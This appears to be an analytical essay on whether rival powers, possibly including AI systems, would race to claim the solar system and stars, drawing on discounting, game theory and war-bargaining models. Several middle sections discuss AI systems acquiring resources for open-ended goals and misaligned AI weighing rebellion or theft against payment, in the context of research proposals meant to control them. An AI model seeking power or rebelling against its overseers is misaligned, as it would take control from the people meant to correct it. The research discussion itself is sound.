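Economists usually describe time preference with a constant yearly discount rate, according to *Why wait?* (2026), which compares how economics, biology and machine learning treat decisions to wait. At a rate of *r*, a benefit that arrives after *t* years keeps 1 ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t* of its value.

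| Yearly discount rate | Value kept after 5 years | After 50 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 95% | 37% |
| 1% | 95% | 61% | 0.005% |
| 10% | 62% | 0.9% | Practically nothing |

An actor that discounts future benefits at 1% a year would place almost no value on a benefit 1,000 years away, but it would value industry in the solar system that pays for itself within five years almost as much as money in hand. A more patient actor would want both the distant benefit and the industry.

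The table leaves out growth. As *Why wait?* points out, anyone deciding whether to wait has to weigh discounting against how much the reward will grow in the meantime. If every factory copies itself once a year, one factory becomes about a million in twenty years. An actor that discounts at 10% a year would value those million factories about 156,000 times as much as the one it has today. It would use the first factory now, instead of letting it copy itself, only if it discounted benefits by more than half for each year of delay. Ordinary impatience would therefore barely slow a race in the solar system.

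Large numbers of stars can also make up for their distance. About 260,000 stars lie within 250 light years. At a discount rate of 1% a year, even the farthest would keep 8% of its value if probes could reach it at close to the speed of light, so the whole group would be worth more than 20,000 stars delivered today. An actor with that rate would ignore any single distant star, but it might still race for all of them if it always wanted more. An actor with a 10% rate would lose interest within a few dozen light years.

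Diminishing returns weaken that motive. Suppose an actor values every doubling of its energy supply equally. Growing from humanity's present energy use to a thousandth of the Sun's output takes about 34 doublings, and taking the rest adds only ten more. Such an actor has a strong reason to go to space but a much weaker one to keep others out.

Concern about rivals can cancel this effect. Two governments might each be content with a thousandth of the Sun's output and still compete for the rest, because each fears what the other could do with it. Twice as many resources in the solar system wouldn't help, since they care about who has more.

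### What waiting costs an actor without rivals

"Astronomical Waste", a 2003 paper by Nick Bostrom, makes the best-known argument that delaying space settlement wastes a great deal. Until people settle other stars, the energy from those stars is lost, and a civilisation that used it might support enormous numbers of worthwhile lives. Yet Bostrom concluded that people who care about this loss should put safety ahead of speed, because a delay would lose only a small part of what extinction would.

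The Sun will shine steadily for about another five billion years, so a year's delay wastes about one part in five billion of its remaining energy. The expansion of the universe causes a similar loss, because distant galaxies are moving away ever faster and each year some pass permanently out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that the "affectable universe", which is everything a light signal sent today could ever reach, loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year.

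That amounts to roughly three galaxies a year out of 20 billion. A million-year delay would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies in reach, and a billion-year delay about 20%. Ord finds similar proportions for probes at any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. He assumes the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion keeps accelerating. If it doesn't, these limits may not apply.

Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that delay should be judged by the fraction of galaxies lost, though he grants that losing whole galaxies might seem to call for a desperate rush. A year's wait is worthwhile if it raises a civilisation's chance of success by one part in five billion, or makes its probes faster by the same proportion. The three galaxies lost by waiting a year are an immense loss in absolute terms, but a slightly better chance of reaching 20 billion galaxies is also an immense gain,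 so counting in absolute terms doesn't favour haste.

A power loses far more by waiting when it has a rival. With yearly doublings, a power that starts a year after an equal rival ends up with a third of the asteroid belt instead of half. That loss of a sixth of the belt is a share over 800 million times larger than the one part in five billion it would have lost without a rival. For a patient actor, then, rivalry is nearly the whole reason to hurry.

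An impatient actor has a reason to hurry because, at a discount rate of 1%, a year's delay reduces the value of a benefit by 1%, which is 50 million times the yearly loss from cosmic expansion. Even a patient government might want a settlement off Earth soon as insurance against a catastrophe, and its leaders might want to see results before they leave office. But a settlement for either purpose could be small and leave almost everything in the solar system unclaimed.

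### Why most goals make resources useful

Some of the actors in a race might be AI systems with goals of their own. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and Will MacAskill, restates Steve Omohundro and Bostrom's argument that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to acquire resources, because more resources make the goal easier to achieve. A system whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to cure diseases both need energy, computers and materials. Training might strengthen this tendency, because many training tasks require AI systems to gather resources.

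This is a good argument that most AI systems would want some resources, but a weaker one that they would want the whole solar system. A system whose only goal is to prove a theorem could use extra computers to check its proof again, but it would gain little after a few checks. The system most likely to join a race to claim space has a goal without a natural end, such as making as many paperclips as possible. It would also need to care about the distant future to race for other stars.

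An AI system that follows instructions might have no goal of acquiring resources and still join the race to claim space because its owner tells it to. The owner's patience and ambition would then matter more than the system's.

### How patient present AI models are

Researchers have tried to measure the patience of language models, mostly by offering them a choice between imaginary sums of money. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models either $1,000 now or between $500 and $30,000 after one to sixty months. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a *hyperbolic* curve, on which value falls quickly at first and then more slowly. In the curve's simplest form, a benefit that arrives after *t* years keeps 1 ÷ (1 + *kt*) of its value, where *k* measures impatience. Larger models' answers fitted this kind of curve better than smaller models' answers did.

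The shape of the discount curve greatly affects how much people today would value resources from distant stars. Under hyperbolic discounting with *k* at 1% a year, a benefit 1,000 years away keeps 9% of its value, compared with 0.005% at a constant rate of 1%. But people's choices about the next five years can't show whether the same curve would hold over a thousand.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a 27-item questionnaire that psychologists use to measure people's discount rate, *k*, per day of delay. The models scored below 0.005 and the human comparison group about 0.013, so the models were three to eight times as patient. If these discount curves held for a full year, people would value a payment due at the end of it at about 17% of its face value, and the models would value it at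 between 39% and 63%.

Even the models would then be far more impatient than somebody who discounts at 10% a year. These rates probably don't measure how anyone plans for the long run, since people who give such answers about small sums also save for retirement. The comparison between models and people is more useful than the rates themselves.

Other experiments cast doubt on whether many models have stable time preferences. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries and found the models near the patient end of the range. But four of the seven valued a payment more if it came later, which makes no economic sense. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, with sums up to about $85. For most of them, including several reasoning models, willingness to wait didn't vary consistently with the size of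 the reward and the length of the delay.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Some of the questions set a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller payment could meet. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, chose the late payment about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Several leading commercial models chose correctly at least 95% of the time, so some of the confusion disappears in stronger systems.

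A model's patience is also fairly easy to change. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* that two reasoning models switched to later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed Qwen3-4B's internal activity while it was running, which multiplied the odds that it would favour a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4.

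None of these experiments asked a model to plan over centuries or offered it a real reward, so they are weak evidence about how a far more capable system would use resources in space. But they suggest that developers will have some choice over how patient their systems are. A government that wanted to win a long race could probably train or instruct its AI systems to value the distant future.

### Training AI systems to want less

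Thornley and MacAskill suggest that developers train AI systems to treat resources as having diminishing value. Such a system would rather have $40 for certain than a coin flip for $100. In their main example, the value that a system places on wealth of *w* dollars is

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*).

The first $100 provides 63% of the greatest possible value and the first $500 provides over 99%, so the rest of the universe would add less than 1%.

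The proposal is mainly meant to make it possible to pay misaligned AI systems not to rebel. Suppose a system thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe. If it valued every unit of resources equally, humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to cooperate. With the formula above, an offer of about $394 is enough, even if the system thinks there is only a 51% chance that humans will pay. Spread over time, that is a wage of about ten cents a day. A system 10,000 times less sensitive to risk would need about $3.94 million, which a company might still afford.

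A system like this would have little reason to risk a war over the asteroids. It might still claim an undefended asteroid, because it would want more resources if taking them carried no risk. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge a similar problem with rebellion. If a system thought it was more likely to succeed in rebelling than to get paid for cooperating, no payment would be large enough to dissuade it. They also warn against too much risk aversion, because a very cautious system would choose a near-certain $10 from stealing over a 51% chance of $394 from working.

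Fear of a rival could make the system want more resources again, even if it would otherwise need few. The proposal also covers only what the AI system wants for itself. Hedge funds pay cautious traders in ways that encourage them to take risks with the fund's money, and Thornley and MacAskill say developers could do the same with cautious AI systems. They present this as a way to keep such systems useful, but it also means an ambitious government could employ AI systems that want little for themselves to claim the solar system on its behalf.

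Early experiments suggest the training can work, though unevenly. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as if they were always given one. They then tested the models on questions in unfamiliar formats. The best versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the standard test questions. For the two Gemma models, direct training worked at least as well. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious and turned down every close gamble it should have taken.

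In all four models, the training also strengthened a preference for immediate rewards. If stronger systems react the same way, training them to want less could also make them less patient. That would reduce their interest in distant stars, but not in industry that recoups its investment within a few years. Dhoot and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, risk aversion learned with small sums carried over only partly to astronomically large ones. A real chance to take the asteroid belt would be an even harder test, and nobody can run it safely in advance.

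### What competition selects for

Even if most actors want little of space, the few that want more might win most of it through competition. Biologists explain some impatience as the result of similar competition. In a growing population, a descendant born later makes up a smaller share of the total, so natural selection favours early reproduction. For the same reason, actors gain by starting early with factories that copy themselves.

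But an actor that wants a large share also has to put off enjoying it. Suppose one power uses all its new machinery to build more and doubles its stock every year, while another uses some of its machinery for other purposes and grows nine-tenths as fast. After fifty years, the first power has 32 times as much as the second. This kind of competition rewards actors that expand early and delay consumption.

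Hanson reached a similar result for interstellar colonists. In his model, colonists selected for speed have unlimited patience with any investment whose returns keep up with the advancing frontier. They would spend a century building faster ships if those ships made up the lost time, but would reject any delay that left their descendants further behind.

Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* describes what life might be like at such a frontier a million years from now. Colonists there spend very little on luxuries, use up each star system as fast as they can, and launch many risky probes, of which on average only one per system founds a new colony. Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of our descendants well.

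A strong central government could prevent this kind of selection by making all colonists follow the same rules. Hanson thinks the crucial time to impose such rules begins when interstellar travel first becomes possible. While the economy at home is growing quickly, a richer and more advanced expedition can overtake anyone who leaves without permission. Once growth slows, those who have left become much harder to stop.

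### Two civilisations with different aims

Carl Shulman used a thought experiment to ask whether actors that only want to expand must beat those with other aims. Two neighbouring civilisations start spreading through an empty universe at the same time. One, the Eudaimonians, wants to fill it with people who lead rich and happy lives. The other, the Locusts, only wants to expand as fast as possible.

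Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would do almost exactly as well, because they can copy the Locusts' strategy and postpone creating happy lives until there is nothing left to claim. Until then, their probes would travel at full speed and build more probes. The probes would need extra instructions for the last stage, but these would add very little to the information they already had to carry. He guesses that the added mass might slow them by one part in a trillion, which would put the Eudaimonians a hundredth of a light year behind over ten billion light years.

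Cosmic expansion limits how far anyone can go, so the race ends long before that tiny handicap matters. In an endless universe, the handicap would eventually decide the race. If the two civilisations split the reachable universe evenly and without waste, the Eudaimonians would get half of what they could have had alone.

The plan depends on the probes keeping their original goals for billions of years. Hanson replied that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a person with that much patience. Computers can also compare several copies of their instructions and correct errors, so the probes' goals should change much less than living things do through mutation.

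Hanson's account of the frontier gives Shulman some support. He expects competition to select only weakly against colonists who leave a few members behind to develop each star system. He also assumes that an invasion would use far more resources than it could gain, so those who stay could hold the system indefinitely. If that assumption is wrong, the Eudaimonians could win their half but lose it as soon as they stopped preparing for war.

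In the solar system, the Eudaimonian strategy is harder for a government than for a probe, because a government's citizens want to benefit now. But providing for them needn't slow the government down for long. Once the economy had grown a thousandfold, giving citizens ten times today's total output would take only 1% of production. Spending on citizens would be a serious drag only if it kept rising in step with growth.

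An actor can't postpone its aims in this way if they concern how it expands. A government might refuse to block sunlight from Earth, for example, or insist on public consent before taking apart an asteroid, and those limits would apply from the beginning. If the limits made its machinery double every thirteen months while a less scrupulous rival's doubled every twelve, the government would have about a fourteenth as much machinery as the rival after fifty years.

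## When rivals would rather race than wait

A simple two-player game can illustrate when rivals would race for the asteroids and when they would wait, but real rivals are rarely equal and have more than two options.

### Racing or waiting

Suppose the whole asteroid belt is worth 1. Each side either races for it or waits until they agree on a division. If both race, each gets half. If both wait, each still gets half, but the belt is worth a fraction *g* more because they have time to plan, avoid accidents and stay out of each other's way. If only one side races, it takes a share *s* = *r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the lead ratio its head start produces. The side that waited gets the rest and uses it carefully, so that part is also worth a fraction *g* more.

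| A side's choice | Its payoff if the rival waits | Its payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | (1 + *g*)/2 | (1 − *s*)(1 + *g*) |
| Race | *s* | 1/2 |

Mutual waiting is stable if neither side gains by racing alone, which requires (1 + *g*)/2 ≥ *s*, or *g* ≥ 2*s* − 1. Mutual racing is stable if neither side gains by waiting alone, which requires (1 − *s*)(1 + *g*) ≤ 1/2.

With a one-year head start and machinery that doubles every year, *r* is 2 and a lone racer gets two-thirds of the belt. If *g* is below 1/3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Between 1/3 and 1/2, it is an *assurance game*, in which each side does better by doing the same as the other. Above 1/2, waiting is better even against a rival that races, because a third of the belt used well is worth more than half of it used in a hurry.

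The range in which both outcomes are stable gets much wider as the lead ratio grows:

| Head start and doubling time | Lead ratio | Racing always pays if *g* is below | Waiting always pays if *g* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months, doubling every year | 1.2 | 0.086 | 0.095 |
| One year, doubling every year | 2 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Three months, doubling every month | 8 | 0.78 | 3.5 |
| One year, doubling every month | 4,096 | about 1 | about 2,000 |

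The lower threshold never rises above 1, because a racer that takes the entire belt gets 1, which is also what half the belt is worth once the belt has doubled in value. The upper threshold has no such limit, because a side left with 1/4,097 of the belt would have to use it about 2,000 times as well to make up for losing its half.

The upper threshold also depends on the generous assumption that a side keeps some of the benefit of careful use after it finds its rival already at work. That side would probably start to hurry too, and if it lost the whole benefit, mutual racing would be stable at any value of *g*.

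There is no good estimate of *g*, which depends partly on how patient a government is. For a government that discounts the future at 1% a year, a fifty-year wait has to make the belt about 1.6 times as valuable to break even, and about 2.2 times as valuable to reach a *g* of 1/3. A government that didn't discount the future would need the belt to become only about 1.3 times as valuable for the same *g*.

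### How sure a side has to be

When both outcomes are stable, each side's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to wait. At a lead ratio of 4,096, a side that values resources in proportion to their amount should wait if it thinks the chance that the other will wait is above roughly 1/*g*. If waiting makes the belt eleven times as valuable, so that *g* is 10, a chance of about 10% is enough.

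A side with diminishing returns needs much more reassurance that its rival will wait. Suppose it values every doubling of its resources equally, and considers using resources better equivalent to having more of them. Then it gains only one doubling if it races alone rather than alongside its rival, but loses most of what it could have had if it waits while its rival races.

| *g* | Confidence needed if value rises in proportion | Confidence needed if every doubling counts equally |
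|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 91% | 99% |
| 2 | 50% | 94% |
| 10 | 10% | 75% |
| 100 | 1% | 43% |

A government that would be content with a modest share of space might still race. It has little to gain by racing, but it could lose a great deal if it waits and has misjudged its rival.

Being able to respond quickly can make both sides less inclined to race. If machinery doubles every year and a side can launch within a month of seeing its rival launch, the lead ratio is only about 1.06, and waiting is always better if *g* is above 3%. But if machinery doubles every month, the same one-month delay gives a lead ratio of 2.

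*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), finds a similar pattern for two AI firms. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its technology. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Only racing is stable at low risk, both racing and restraint are stable at intermediate risk, and only restraint is stable at high risk. If firms can hide their progress for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

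Their model applies to space only if a race there endangers both sides. A war would endanger both, and so might factories that nobody can stop from copying themselves. If both governments thought a race to the asteroids was safe, they would be in the low-risk case and would race.

It is hard to tell which game real rivals are playing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes supporters of a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) as treating it as a prisoner's dilemma. It objects that when one side races, its opponents become more likely to race too. If that is true, a side can't treat its rival's choice as fixed, and shouldn't expect to be the only one racing.

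Leaders' statements also provide some evidence. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered, according to *Racing to Ruin*, also by Fudenberg and Koh (2026). Taken at face value, his answer describes an assurance game, since in a prisoner's dilemma he would want to press on while the others paused. But the answer didn't commit him to anything, and a firm that planned to cheat would give the same one.

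### Spending that cancels out

The game above treats racing as free apart from the lost benefit of waiting. In a different model, the two sides burn resources to win a larger share. Each owns half of one galaxy, worth 0.5, and they compete for a second galaxy worth 1. Each decides how much of what it owns to spend on the contest, and wins a share of the second galaxy in proportion to its spending. If one side spends *a* and the other *b*, the first ends up with

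(0.5 − *a*) + *a*/(*a* + *b*).

Each side should keep spending until the gain from spending slightly more equals the extra amount spent. If a side spends *a* and its rival spends *b*, this happens when *b*/(*a* + *b*)² = 1. Since the two sides are alike, both spend 0.25, split the second galaxy evenly, and end up with 0.75 each. If neither had spent anything, they would still have split it evenly and had 1 each.

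Low spending isn't stable because it is easy to outbid. If both sides spend 0.01, either can spend another 0.01 and raise its share from a half to two-thirds. The other side then has to spend more to win back its half. This continues until both spend 0.25, at which point spending another 0.01 would gain slightly less than 0.01.

The loss comes from the rules of the contest, and the two sides would waste half of the first galaxy even if they understood each other perfectly. Trust helps in an assurance game but not here, because a side that was certain its rival would spend nothing could spend a tiny amount and take the whole second galaxy. Fear doesn't make things worse either, since the best response to a rival that spends 0.5 is to spend about 0.21, less than against a rival that spends 0.25.

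The estimate of waste assumes that each side's share rises in proportion to the resources it commits, which is doubtful for probes. Speed takes so little of a civilisation's resources that committing more might hardly change who arrives first. If each side's share is instead proportional to its commitment raised to an exponent *m*, each uses up *m*/4 of the first galaxy's resources. With *m* at 0.01, the two sides together use up only half a per cent.

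Defenders of the contest model reply that a side could spend the extra resources on more ships, or on warships to escort them. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how hard it is to take a place from somebody who already holds it. Distance probably favours the defender, since an attacker has to bring everything it needs. But the most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they can't dodge.

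Time may also limit the waste. If colonists can use a star's energy only as fast as it burns, they can't spend much of it before the frontier has moved on. A race that used all of the Sun's light for a million years would consume about 0.02% of the energy the Sun has left to emit. Hanson's "Burning the Cosmic Commons" doesn't estimate what fraction of the resources would be lost, so his model is compatible with a loss that small. Heavy waste becomes more plausible if colonists can turn matter into energy quickly, perhaps with small black holes, and can only travel short distances at a time. Each colony would then always have new targets nearby and plenty of fuel to reach them.

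The contest model is a good explanation of why rivals might waste resources that none of them wants to waste, but it is almost no use for estimating how much, because nobody knows how strongly extra spending would affect each rival's share.

### Cutting safety to get ahead

Rivals can also gain speed by taking less care. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and suggests that the model also fits other races where finishing first brings a large advantage. In a race for the asteroids, a team might skip testing whether its factories stop copying themselves when told to.

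Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where they don't mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

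More rivals usually mean less safety, because a team bears the extra risk from its own shortcuts only if it wins. Each of two equal teams wins half the time, while each of five wins a fifth of the time, so teams with more rivals have less reason to avoid shortcuts. If nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, each of the *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1, which is full safety.

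Knowledge of the competition tends to make matters worse. With *μ* at 4 and enmity at its maximum, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even their own | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own skill | 8% | 33% |
| Everybody's skill | 23% | 45% |

When all skills are public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second-best team, and the leader takes less care when that lead is small. Halving the enmity reduces the risks in the bottom row to 12% and 27%.

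Extra teams can make the race safer, however, if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than shortcuts. With *μ* at 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and when there are more teams, the best one is less likely to be weak.

The model has a single winner, but several powers can share the asteroid belt, so it probably overstates the pressure in a race for space. It fits better if the leader could dominate everyone else. Unequal resources could add to the danger. Sandberg expects that in a race for the stars, the richer group could secure the reliable targets and leave the poorer one to try risky probes.

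Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every team is equally hostile to its rivals. If one side minds its rival's success less, it might give way. Suppose winning is worth 3 to each side and a disaster is worth 0. The cautious side values its rival's victory at 2, and the reckless side values it at 0. Each in turn can concede, pass, or take a gamble with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

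The cautious side moves first. It knows that if it passes, the reckless side will gamble, since 60% of 3 is more than 50% of 3. Passing is therefore worth only 1.2 to the cautious side, compared with 1.8 for gambling and 2 for conceding, so it concedes. The reckless side wins everything without a race or a disaster.

### Races that start by mistake

Whether a false alarm can start a race depends on which game the rivals are in. In a prisoner's dilemma they would race anyway, so an alarm can only make them start sooner. If waiting is always the better choice, they can ignore the alarm. In an assurance game, one false report can start a race. For example, with a lead ratio of 4,096 and *g* at 1.1, a government that was 95% sure its rival would wait should start racing once its confidence drops to 90%.

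The government doesn't even have to believe the report. It may know that a supposed launch site is a fertiliser plant, but think there is a 10% chance that its rival is about to race because of a similar mistake. It then has a reason to race first, and anyone on the other side who suspected it of planning to do so was right.

Exaggerated claims about a rival's technology can do more damage than false reports about its plans. Suppose *g* is 0.6 and machinery really doubles once a year, so a one-year lead gives a ratio of 2. Both governments should wait, whatever the other does. If both believe that machinery doubles every month, they will think the ratio is 4,096, and each will race even if it is sure the other is waiting. Companies that want investment and agencies that want larger budgets have reasons to make such claims.

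In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, exaggerating a rival's progress also makes the leader less careful. With maximum enmity and all skills public, a leader that is 0.6 ahead in skill runs a 40% risk of disaster. If someone convinces it that its lead is only 0.2, it runs an 80% risk.

*Racing to Ruin* examines how much two firms have to trust each other before they will stop developing a dangerous technology. Once a firm stops, it can't start again, and its rival finds out only after a delay. Each firm also thinks the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. If trust is too low, even two sensible firms race until a disaster happens, because neither expects its rival to stop in response if it stops first.

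Rivals can stop racing with fairly little trust if the danger is great enough. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if we treat the rates as yearly, continued racing causes a disaster about once a year on average. If news of a stop takes two years on average to arrive, both firms are certain to race only if each puts the chance that the other is sensible below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, stopping together and racing forever are both stable. Above 17%, two sensible firms become less likely to race forever as their trust grows. If the danger were 40% lower, they would be certain to race whenever that chance was below about 38%. A race for the asteroids would probably be less dangerous still, so suspicion alone could more easily keep it going.

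At some levels of trust, faster news can destroy a plan to stop together, because it tempts each firm to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news travels faster still. In the same example, with trust at about 8%, stopping together fails once the average delay falls below 2.3 years, and stopping first is worthwhile only when the delay is under about seven months.

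This conflicts less than it might seem with Armstrong and colleagues' finding about too much information, because their teams learn how skilled their rivals are, while the firms in *Racing to Ruin* learn whether a rival has stopped. Governments that want to avoid a race would therefore gain more from seeing what their rivals' machines are doing than from knowing how capable those machines are.

A race would make such mistakes harder to correct. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy. When governments hide their work, rumours about it are harder for others to disprove.

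Even a rare mistake can become likely over a long wait. If each year brings a 2% chance of a false alarm convincing enough to start a race, the chance of at least one in fifty years is 64%. The harm depends on how quickly the two sides discover the error. A government could probably agree to switch off one factory that it launched by mistake. After ten doublings, it would have about a thousand and would be much less willing to give them up.

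## Why rivals may fail to agree on restraint

If a race to claim space would leave both sides worse off, they should be able to agree not to race and to share what they save. Political scientists face the same puzzle about war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, points out that both sides lose something by fighting, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both prefer to war. If a war would probably leave one side with 80% of some territory, for instance, the two could divide it that way in advance and keep what the war would have destroyed. The lack of a world government to stop them fighting doesn't explain why they can't find such a settlement themselves.

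Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why rivals fail to agree. Leaders may hide what they know about their own strength, or they may be unable to promise credibly that they will keep a deal after circumstances change. He also considers prizes that can't be divided, such as a throne, but thinks rivals can usually solve this with side payments or by taking turns. The asteroid belt is easier to divide than most prizes.

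### Hidden strength

Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders knew how good their army had become, but Russia's leaders didn't. They refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because they thought Japan wouldn't dare attack. Japan couldn't correct this by claiming to be strong, because Russia would have expected it to boast even if its army were weak. If Japan had explained how it planned to win, Russia could have prepared.

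Two AI powers could fail to reach a deal because one of them is hiding a capability. Suppose they dispute a prize worth 1, the winner takes everything, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whatever the outcome. One side thinks they are evenly matched, so it expects 0.4 from a fight and will offer its rival at most 0.6. But the rival has a secret AI system that gives it an 80% chance of winning, so it expects 0.7 from a fight and turns the offer down. It could demonstrate the system to get a better offer, but the other side might then copy it or find a defence.

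According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post that applies Fearon's ideas to AI, satellite images can show roughly how much computing power a country has, but not which algorithms it runs. This gap in knowledge will widen if companies keep their best models to themselves for longer. According to the post, openness should make war less likely on the whole, but a country could also become more alarmed as it learns more about its rival.

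Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, observes that British leaders in the 1930s were at first unsure how much Hitler wanted. As they became surer, they became more convinced that they couldn't accept his demands. Powell concludes that a lack of information can't fully explain war.

### A promise that would not last

The other explanation is that one side may be about to become much stronger. Suppose, for illustration, that a government and its rival are equally strong now and dispute a prize worth 1. As before, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and the winner takes everything. Each side's chance of winning is its share of their combined strength. If the government fights today, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so it will accept any lasting deal that gives it at least that much.

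Now suppose the rival will soon grow and the government won't.

| Rival's later strength | Its chance of winning | What it could expect from a fight | The most it would concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the government's | 50% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Twice the government's | 67% | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Four times the government's | 80% | 0.7 | 0.3 |

If the rival will be twice as strong, it can promise the government 0.4 and would keep that promise because fighting would leave it worse off. If it will be four times as strong, it would break any promise above 0.3. The government can foresee this, so it does better to strike now, even though fighting wastes 0.2 that the two could have shared.

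Powell's general rule is that rivals will fight if the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what they save together by not fighting. Here the surplus is 0.2. The rival's chance of winning rises by 0.17 if it becomes twice as strong, which is less than the surplus, and by 0.3 if it becomes four times as strong, which is more.

A shift smaller than the surplus makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. Once the rival is twice as strong, the government could expect only 0.23 from a fight, so it would accept an offer only slightly above that. If the government expects the rival to bargain that hard, it will still prefer to fight today.

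Nobody in this example is lying or mistaken about the other side. Fearon stresses that the weakening side may fear the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but everyone could see that nothing would hold it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this worry made Germany more willing to risk a war, though it probably didn't cause the war by itself.

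### Power shifts when industry copies itself

In the example, the government is better off striking first if its rival will become more than about 2.3 times as strong. That threshold depends on the losses from fighting. The table shows how soon a rival would reach the threshold if its total strength doubled every year or every month while the government's stayed the same.

| Cost of a fight to each side | Rival's strength above which striking first pays | Time to reach it with yearly doublings | With monthly doublings |
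|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.5 times | 7 months | 18 days |
| 0.1 | 2.3 times | 15 months | 5 weeks |
| 0.2 | 9 times | 3 years | 3 months |
| 0.25 or more | No limit | Never | Never |

The table gives the losses from war as shares of the prize, which could be the whole solar system. A government that valued resources strictly in proportion to their amount might therefore count even the destruction of its own cities in a nuclear war as a small loss. Most governments would put a much higher value on their cities, so they would have little reason to start a war over space unless they expected the winner to dominate them.

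A factory in space would also start too small to shift the balance of power. Suppose a rival's first machines off Earth add a thousandth to its strength, and that this addition doubles repeatedly. After eight doublings the rival is only about a quarter stronger, but two and a half doublings later it passes the 2.3 limit. A government that thinks ahead would rather destroy a few factories early than a thousand later. Early sabotage is more tempting because it would also cost less than a war.

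Faster growth makes it harder for a rising side to compensate its rival. In Powell's model, the two sides divide a stream of benefits each year, so a side that is slowly getting stronger can make up for it by taking less than its share in the meantime. But it can't give up more than the total available now. A country with self-replicating machines might have little to offer today and an enormous amount in ten years, which would make it hard to offer enough in advance.

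Fearon also suggests handing over part of the source of power itself. European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, which gave those rivals less reason to attack. In space, the leader could give the follower working factories. In the example, the follower would need about 30% of the combined machinery to keep the leader below the limit. If both stocks then grew at the same rate, neither side would have to rely on the other's promises. But few governments would want to give a rival their most advanced technology, and the follower would have to be able to run the factories as well as the leader does.

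Small concessions can be dangerous if they help the other side demand more. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Asteroids could pose the same problem, since whoever gets some can use them to build the means to take others. But concessions like these make war certain only if a small transfer causes a large jump in power. By Powell's formula, if fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, the transfer has to raise one side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. A single asteroid wouldn't raise it that much, but the first factory that can copy itself might.

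Even rivals that stay equally strong may be unable to keep the peace if attacking brings a large advantage. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. Suppose the attacker wins 65% of the time and fighting loses each side 0.1 of the prize's value. Each side can then expect 0.55 of the prize by attacking, and no division gives both of them that much. If the attacker wins only 55% of the time, each can expect 0.45, so an even split is enough to keep the peace.

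Large solar collectors can't dodge, so attackers in space might gain such an advantage by striking first that no deal would be worth making. Fearon doubts that this extreme case is common on Earth. He finds no evidence that European leaders thought they faced it in July 1914, even though they had great faith in striking first.

Powell adds that rivals may fight so that they no longer have to spend resources guarding against each other. In the example, an even split gives each side 0.5. If permanent defence would reduce that by more than 0.1, each side would do better to fight now and try to end the threat.

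### Checking a deal in space

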